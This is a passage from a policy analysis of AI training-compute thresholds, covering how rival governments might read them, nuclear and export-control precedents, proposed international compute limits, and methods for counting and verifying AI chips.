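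| What the observer sees | Chance if leaders are fearful | Chance if they are unworried | Observer's new belief that they are fearful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A disclosure law | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| A law that halts development, including by the military | 0.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| A law that halts development but exempts the military | 0.3 | 0.15 | 67% |
| No law that halts development | 0.7 | 0.97 | 42% |

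The first result comes from Bayes' rule. Starting from 50%, the chance that the leaders are fearful and pass a disclosure law is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The chance that they are unworried and pass one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The law exists in both cases, so the new belief is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25) ≈ 55%

Leaders who are not worried about AI may still pass a disclosure law to reassure voters, learn about the industry or head off something stricter. They have few reasons to halt their own country's development, so a law that did so would be strong evidence of fear. A military exemption would weaken that evidence, because leaders who planned to build the most powerful systems in secret could also accept the law.

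Even fearful leaders will usually fail to pass a halting law, because industry resists or because they worry that rivals won't follow. The absence of such a law (the last row of the table) therefore lowers the observer's estimate that leaders are fearful only slightly, from 50% to 42%. A rival would be wrong to conclude from today's light laws that nobody in Washington or Brussels is frightened.

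A suspicious observer will also learn less than a neutral one. An observer whose initial belief is 10% moves to only 12% after seeing the disclosure law, and to 53% after seeing the law that halts everybody. Several weak laws together also provide little evidence. If three American states had independently passed disclosure laws with the odds above, and their lawmakers' fears matched those of the national leadership, the three laws would raise a neutral observer's belief to about 63%. But New York and Illinois largely copied California, so the second and third laws add much less evidence than the first.

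The number in a statute is almost no help in inferring where leaders think danger begins, which is a separate question from whether they are afraid. Suppose a rival considers 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 equally likely to be the country's real danger line. If lawmakers would have copied 10^26 from an earlier text in all three cases, seeing it in the statute leaves the three equally likely. American lawmakers have copied the number in roughly this way.

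### Stopping just short

Two governments that did agree to stop at a number would still be tempted to creep up to it. The political scientist Dan Altman studies the fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without permission and bets that its adversary will tolerate it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares this to grabbing a man's wallet instead of demanding it at gunpoint, and gives Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea as an example. The bet often succeeds. Of the 36 island seizures he counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands provoked a war.

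Such a bet works best where an adversary's red lines are weak. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an unclear border or an island between two countries. Altman argues that a red line is vulnerable if it is imprecise, arbitrary, incomplete or impossible to verify.

A compute threshold's greatest strength is its precision, since 1.2 × 10^26 operations is clearly more than 10^26. Disputes about what to count would remain, but a detailed rulebook like the European Commission's could settle many of them.

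A precise line also shows a rival exactly how far it can go, which matters a great deal if the line has other weaknesses. If the line were 10^26 operations, it would be hard to justify sabotage over a run of 1.01 × 10^26 when one of 0.99 × 10^26 was acceptable, and the next run could be a little larger. A compute line also doesn't account for better methods, so a state could stop at 9.5 × 10^25 operations every year and still build more capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 2.8-fold a year, the next year's model would match one that took about 2.7 × 10^26 with the old methods. The state would have gone well past the capability that the line first marked without breaking the terms of the agreement.

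Training a model may also be harder to reverse than seizing land. An army can retake an island, but recovering a model is harder once a state has copied its parameters to many places, which can take only hours. Altman often favours tripwires, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whom the Soviet Union could not have overrun without risking a wider war. A rival can take a training run past 10^26 operations without having to attack any such force.

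Altman's theory is limited by its assumption that adversaries are reluctant to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* considers this a poor description of India and Pakistan. In 1999 Pakistani troops quietly occupied positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. This was a textbook attempt to advance without attacking, but India used force as soon as it discovered the troops, and Pakistan lost its gains. India still kept its troops on its side of the line, probably because Pakistan had nuclear weapons.

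An AI power that considered sabotage routine might ignore the difference between 9.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and act whenever a project worried it, in which case staying just below a published threshold would offer little protection.

### The programmes that these laws leave out

The statutes are least informative about a government's own AI programme, which a rival has most reason to fear. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers systems, whereas the 10^25 threshold applies to models. But a defence ministry that trained a model for its own use would also avoid the duties for models, because it would not place the model on the market. Those duties would apply if a contractor also sold the model to civilian customers in Europe.

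California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity, which an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. A company that builds a frontier model for the Pentagon is still a frontier developer, but it can redact its public documents to protect national security. It must explain the redactions only as far as security allows, though it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The state must also omit anything that would compromise national security from its annual incident report.

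A rival can learn very little from these exclusions about whether a country has a secret project, because almost any legislature would exempt the armed forces even if they were building nothing dangerous. American states have even less choice, because under the Constitution they generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. The rival therefore cannot tell from the law whether the military is cautious or reckless.

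### Whose judgement does a statute represent?

Most of the people who wrote these laws would not be the ones to order or stop a national programme. In the United States, the president would make that decision, with money from Congress. California's governor and Legislature have no say in it, and the Constitution forbids states from making treaties. Even if California promised restraint, China could not rely on it.

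The EU has a comparable problem because its founding treaty leaves national security solely to each member state. The Commission can fine a company for failing to report a model above 10^25 FLOP, but it could not order a French defence laboratory to stop training one. A rival would therefore learn more about French intentions from the French president than from the AI Act.

State law can foreshadow national policy, however. California's SB 53 has already spread to two other states, and the proposed FRONTIER Act uses its compute figure. California is also home to the leading companies that an American national programme would probably rely on. A foreign analyst therefore has good reason to read SB 53 as a clue to where American politics may be heading, but not as the national government's verdict on danger.

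SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that lawmakers lack. Ziosi and colleagues, in a Carnegie Endowment study, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law's supporters don't present it as a verdict on where catastrophe begins, and legislators who knew that would have less need of such a law. A rival who takes 10^26 as their answer has therefore misunderstood why they passed it.

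A rival government can learn more from the documents the law makes companies publish than from the law's numerical threshold, because it can compare a company's safety framework from year to year. But a framework describes only the company's own concerns, not those of the government that passed the law.

### Can a rival see a crossing?

Even a rival that knew what a threshold meant would often be unable to tell whether a model had crossed it. Companies report their compute figures to the EU in confidence, and the AI Act doesn't require the EU's public list of models with systemic risk to include those figures. The list could also include models below the threshold.

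In California a developer publishes its transparency report when it releases a model, which may be months after the training run passed 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of required contents doesn't include training compute. A developer can also meet the requirement with a system card, the safety document that leading companies already publish with new models. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company published a system card because its model crossed the threshold or because it always publishes one.

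Legislators also made the law less revealing during negotiations. An earlier version would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use. Companies now only summarise these assessments for a state office, which must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know.

Officials also depend on the companies' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they can't check those figures independently, and they have no technical way to confirm that a company has disclosed every relevant training run or to detect whether it has split a run between places with separate reporting rules. A foreign government reading the regulator's list can't verify the figures either.

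Uuk describes an open letter of November 2026 in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Verification would give the EU better information, but a rival would benefit only if the EU shared it.

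A rival can gather its own evidence by detecting the heat and power use of large data centres, recruiting employees as spies, or breaking into a company's computers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. Anthropic's disclosure also showed that even careful outside estimates of training compute can be far off.

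### Should AI red lines be clear or vague?

Supporters of AI deterrence think rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects for it to work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness about where the lines are, and they have a point, since nuclear powers have often deterred each other without defining every provocation in advance. A project to build superintelligence would need a great deal of equipment and thousands of staff, so a rival might notice it without knowing how many operations were used to train its latest model.

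Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, and MIRI would rely on earlier lines that outsiders can monitor more easily. An earlier line gives a worried state more time, but it also prohibits more harmless activity, so the rival has to give up more.

People who argue about the clarity of a red line often mean different things by it. A red line has a demand (what the other side must not do) and a consequence (what will happen if it does). In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles or an organised combat force in Cuba. His demand was fairly clear, but the consequence was vague, which left him free to choose a naval blockade over an invasion when he learned of the missiles.

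Kennedy's clear warning about combat forces in Cuba achieved less. The Soviet Union had about 41,000 troops there, far more than American intelligence realised. A clear demand is of limited use if the state making it cannot tell whether the other side has complied.

Kennedy's combination seems better for AI too. A government that fixes its response in advance may have to choose between an attack it doesn't want and a humiliating retreat. Vague demands have the advantage of marking no obvious safe zone just below the line, but a rival that doesn't know what to avoid may provoke a response by accident, and even experts disagree about which AI projects are dangerous.

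The existing statutes specify which companies have duties and what fines those companies face. They impose no obligations on foreign governments, so they don't specify what a rival state must not build or what would happen if it did. To turn the 10^26 threshold into a red line, a government would have to add both the prohibition and the consequence in a declaration or an agreement.

A rival would also have to avoid focusing on the number simply because it is easy to count. Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) argues that American debates in the Cold War concentrated on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes, and neglected the Soviet goals that determined how much these mattered. He sees the same preference for tangible indicators in the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb, which focused too much on where to set a red line. A count of operations is also very tangible, but it doesn't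 show a country's goals, since two countries could both stop at 10^26, one to avoid a catastrophe and the other to wait for better algorithms.

### How have governments read foreign thresholds?

There is no well-known case of a government treating another country's compute threshold as a statement of where that country thinks AI becomes dangerous, though intelligence services may have written such assessments in secret. Governments have reacted to foreign compute rules in other ways.

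South Korea used the American threshold of 10^26 operations as a precedent when it chose its own, but China saw American compute rules as an attempt to hold it back. China's commerce ministry condemned the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 as an abuse of export controls, and the country's standards committee lists foreign controls on chips among the risks to AI safety. China's reading of the rule was reasonable. It also makes 10^26 harder to establish as a shared limit, because Chinese officials first encountered the number in export policy, as part of an effort to contain China.

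More forceful actions can be ambiguous too. When the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it imposed a cost on a leading American company, which made the action a more credible signal under Fearon's theory. A foreign observer could have concluded that Washington was afraid of the model or, because the order forbade access by foreign nationals, that it wanted to keep a valuable weapon to itself.

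Governments that want to know each other's fears seem to be turning to diplomacy. After the American midterm elections, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, as Uuk reports. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. A dialogue, unlike a statute, lets each side ask what the other would do if a model began to design its successor, and compare the answer with what the other side is building.

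## Have numerical limits between rivals worked, and what would one for AI need?

Rivals have kept to numerical limits for years, even when the number was only loosely related to the danger. These limits worked best when each side could check what the other was doing and when technical progress did not change what the number meant. A shared limit on training compute would not yet meet either condition.

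### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This was a stopping threshold, unlike the AI thresholds now in force, and it applied to the two countries' own weapons programmes.

A bomb much smaller than 150 kilotons can destroy a city, so the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did not mark the point at which weapons become dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to slow the development of large new warheads without giving up testing, and critics complained that the limit allowed most of the tests either side wanted. Designers could also test a warhead at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full strength. The American W88 warhead, from the 1980s, has an estimated yield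 about three times the limit.

Each side checked the other from a distance by recording the shaking of the ground. Seismologists estimate yield from an explosion's magnitude, m, with a formula of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The seismic magnitude of a test is a + b log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and a and b depend on the local rock. The rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. In one widely used pair of formulas, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81 for Nevada, while a is 4.45 and b is 0.75 for Kazakhstan. A legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada values to it would get about 460 kilotons and report a flagrant violation.

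American officials corrected for the difference in rock, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. It also said its seismic method was accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test it measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with Soviet compliance.

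The two governments eased the dispute by measuring tests together. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet teams each measured an explosion at the other's test site. One method calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements for any test the other planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty took effect that December, less than two months after the last Soviet test. Since 1976, both countries had said they would observe the limit, so it restrained them for fourteen years before they had a good way to check it.

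They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement would need a similar allowance, because even an honest developer's estimate of training compute can be off by 30%. Governments could also copy the joint measurements by training a model together and checking whether their instruments measured the total compute correctly.

The comparison fails on detection, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP emits nothing as distinctive as the seismic waves from a large underground explosion, which cross borders whether or not the tester cooperates.

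### Uranium and the bomb's worth of material

Nuclear safeguards use numbers that are much closer to the danger. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, counts uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above. It also defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

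Even these figures are approximations. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that skilled designers could build a bomb with only about an eighth of the IAEA's amounts. The agency kept its figures. Inspectors use them mainly to plan how often to visit and how much missing material they must be able to detect.

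The enrichment percentage can also be misleading. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 5% takes about two-thirds of the effort needed to reach 90%, reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths, and reaching 60% takes 97%. A country with a large stock of 20% uranium is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the percentage.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67% and the enriched stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Together with limits on centrifuges, these caps were meant to keep Iran about a year from producing enough material for one bomb, to give other countries time to respond. No lawmaker has derived an AI threshold from a danger in this way.

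One earlier line resembles the danger lines of AI deterrence even more closely. At the United Nations in 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon bomb and warned that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20% for one weapon, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran kept enriching, but it stayed below that amount until an interim deal in November 2013 by converting part of its stock into a form less convenient for bomb-making. Iran may have had other reasons, but it appears to have understood the numerical limit and the explicit threat behind it, and stopped short.

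IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers, install cameras and collect dust whose particles reveal how far a plant has enriched. These methods showed how far Iran had gone, but they could not keep the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in force without the political bargain behind it. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran exceeded the agreement's caps the following year. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's estimate, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment sites.

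The main difference between uranium and AI is that a bomb design that needed 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in 1976 still needs 25 kilograms, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Stealing uranium also reduces the owner's stock, whereas anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them without limit.

### Computers that outgrew their limits

The history of American computer export controls is the closest of the three to the problem with compute thresholds. During and after the Cold War, officials restricted sales of fast computers that might help rivals design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s they measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company that wanted to sell a machine above the limit needed a licence. These are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

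| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every sixteen months. Officials raised it because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon.

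The link to danger was weak from the beginning, because American scientists had designed the first hydrogen bombs with computers far slower than a 1990s desktop. Seymour Goodman and colleagues, who studied the controls for the government in the 1990s, explained that such a limit makes sense only if it is above the speed of machines that anyone can buy, since no government can control those, and below the speed that important military uses require. Once ordinary machines are fast enough for those uses, no limit can meet both conditions.

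Checking was also difficult. In 1997 Congress ordered officials to visit certain machines after export, but visits in China required Chinese permission. Buyers could also link many computers, each below the limit, into a powerful cluster. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective. Officials replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed in 2006.

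An AI limit could follow the same course. It would have to fall to keep marking the same capability, but companies would press governments to raise it, as the computer industry did. The export limits rose because they had become impractical, so their rise is not evidence that the machines had become less useful for weapons.

Sellers also design products to fall just within a limit. When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips and sold it there as the A800. US officials tightened the rule a year later.

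The comparison is imperfect because export controls don't restrain the country that writes them, and China never agreed to them. A limit between rivals would have to bind both, and each would have as much reason to resist being measured as to want the other measured accurately.

### Limits in the proposed AI agreements

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would use compute as a stopping threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which contain numbers: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI; the Pause Button proposal, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre.

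| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Ban on computing speed above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None, but monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

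The 10^25 figure in the second row is an example that Al Ramiah and colleagues take from regulatory proposals. It is an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and they don't clearly adopt it as their own ban.

The strictest ban sets its compute limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, that difference equals a little over six years of progress in algorithms.

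The proposed limits differ because their proponents want to stop AI at different points. Scher and colleagues want to halt general AI progress before anyone builds superintelligence. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they set it below the frontier. Their proposal would ban new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). People could still use existing models, but further training of models that predate the agreement would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

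A ban at 10^27 FLOP leaves developers much more room. By public estimates, no company had trained a model that large when Miotti and Aguirre published their proposals, and developers could have kept training models up to that size with a licence. This makes the limit easier to accept but less likely to stop a dangerous model. For example, the ban would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, so control over them would have depended on how strictly officials granted licences.

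Limits on computing speed support limits on total computation. A computer running at Miotti's maximum speed would take over three years to perform 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's, it would take about 116 days. Scher and colleagues would let people own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the aim is to prevent superintelligence without covering most household and personal use. The chip rule protects the main ban, set at 10^24 operations, fairly well, because 16 chips at half their peak speed would take four years to reach it. It protects the lower limits poorly, because the same chips would pass the 10^23 limit on further training in about five months and the 10^22 line for monitoring in two weeks.

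### How the limits would change

Belfield would have a compute threshold trigger monitoring rather than a ban, and expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. Drafters who want to hold capability down need a threshold that falls or stays low. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts recalibrate the threshold with a broad set of capability tests. If developers could reach a score that once took 10^25 FLOP with half as much compute, the experts could halve the limit. The tests would not have to detect every dangerous ability, because they would only adjust the number.

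Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement took effect. The United States and China would initially control the agreement through a council small enough to act quickly. The proposal would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because a limit that had to fall every year would eventually cover home computers. A sudden advance could also break the agreement before any panel could meet, since the transformer alone saved about two years' worth of compute.

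The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan. Approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an official list, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so a government might never be sure that its rival was complying.

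They also warn that their plan has to start before developers train a dangerous model, because a ban on training doesn't control models that already exist. A model rated Critical for cyberattacks is already on sale, so an agreement signed now would need rules for running such models as well as for training new ones.

### Counting the chips

To enforce a compute limit, governments have to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that owners have hidden, and making sure that monitored chips are not used to break the agreement.

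New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He would use this concentration to encourage countries to accept inspections, by allowing only those that do to import the best chips. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

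Records of existing chips have large gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the threshold for each proposed ban, assuming it runs at half its peak speed.

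| Hidden H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | Over 600 years | Very low from outside |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years | Low |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months | High, even with concealment |

The strictest limit is therefore the hardest to enforce. A cheat would need roughly 100,000 chips to pass 10^27 FLOP within a year, and would struggle to hide them, but could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. Better algorithms make this problem worse, because negotiators must then choose between a limit too high to prevent danger and one too low to check.

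Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study. The study's automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may detect data centres more reliably, but a state might hide one better by building it underground.

### Looking inside the data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a banned training run from permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty possible mechanisms and finds physical inspection ready to use. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and compare power records with what the operator has declared. They cannot watch everything all the time, and a company or government may object to foreign inspectors near its most valuable models.

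Software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise training as something else. False alarms would also add up. If inspectors checked 1,000 permitted jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of them, they would have 50 accusations to resolve.

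A more ambitious approach is to build the record-keeping into the chips. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip could tamper with them. A secure meter would count operations inside a protected enclosure and could stop the chip when it reached an authorised amount. One design would take up less than 1% of the chip, but no working prototype exists. The published estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had a meter. On that estimate, governments that began in January 2027 would have a widely deployed system between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

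Checking a chip's location is simpler. A trusted server can send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away. A network of these servers might cost under $1 million over several years. It can show that a registered chip has not left the country, but it can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it.

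After a training run, inspectors could also check the developer's account of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether one saved copy led to the next. This might confirm that a declared run took 8 × 10^23 FLOP and not 3 × 10^24. Researchers have yet to produce a version that is both efficient and provably secure, and no such check can reveal a run the developer never declared.

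Splitting the work is another way around the rules. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. As these methods improve, a developer could spread a large run across many sites that each look too small to matter.

These mechanisms don't have to be perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a standard like the IAEA's, under which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That would suit an agreement where violations take a long time, as enriching uranium for a bomb usually does. It suits AI less well if a violator can finish training and copy the model elsewhere before anyone inspects the hardware.

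How the United States and China would check each other is still largely unresolved. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model it or analyse what would follow a violation. Scher and colleagues propose responses to violations, from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project. The nuclear test dispute suggests that the two powers should test their measuring methods on each other's sites before they have to judge an accusation.

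### The search for a forum

Diplomacy on AI limits sped up in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. On 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the leaders of Norway and Finland, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, published a two-page paper suggesting a global supervisory regime. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

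The Norwegian and Finnish initiative became a call for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backed it and 20 other countries signed it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). European Council president António Costa said at the UN General Assembly that the UN should have a central role in setting global standards (*EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

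The United States rejected any push to regulate AI as Canada and other countries called for stronger oversight at the UN, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". His government has nonetheless agreed with China to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, which is important because a compute limit without those two countries would leave out most frontier AI development.

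Canada's Technology Stability Board does not exist yet. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international safety organisation with his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies on 22 September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When reporters asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). On 3 December he told reporters that countries needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

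The published accounts of these efforts describe institutions and principles, but no limit measured in computing operations. Setting up institutions and principles first may be sensible, and Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building before any ban. A board could begin with a common rule for counting training compute, which the EU and California still lack, and then organise joint measurements like those of 1988. Governments would not need to agree on where danger begins for either step.

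Europe's plans could make a later limit harder to negotiate. In their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, EU leaders talked about safety but also called for more investment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Commission is planning seven "gigafactories" for AI computing, with about €30 billion of funding. A low limit on training would reduce the value of those sites, and countries behind the frontier may suspect that a freeze would preserve the lead of the countries ahead of them.

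The EU hopes that the American midterm elections have improved the prospects for a pact. Uuk reports that von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. EU leaders plan to return to the subject in February 2027, a month after the new Congress convenes. But the American constitution gives the power to negotiate treaties to the president, not Congress.
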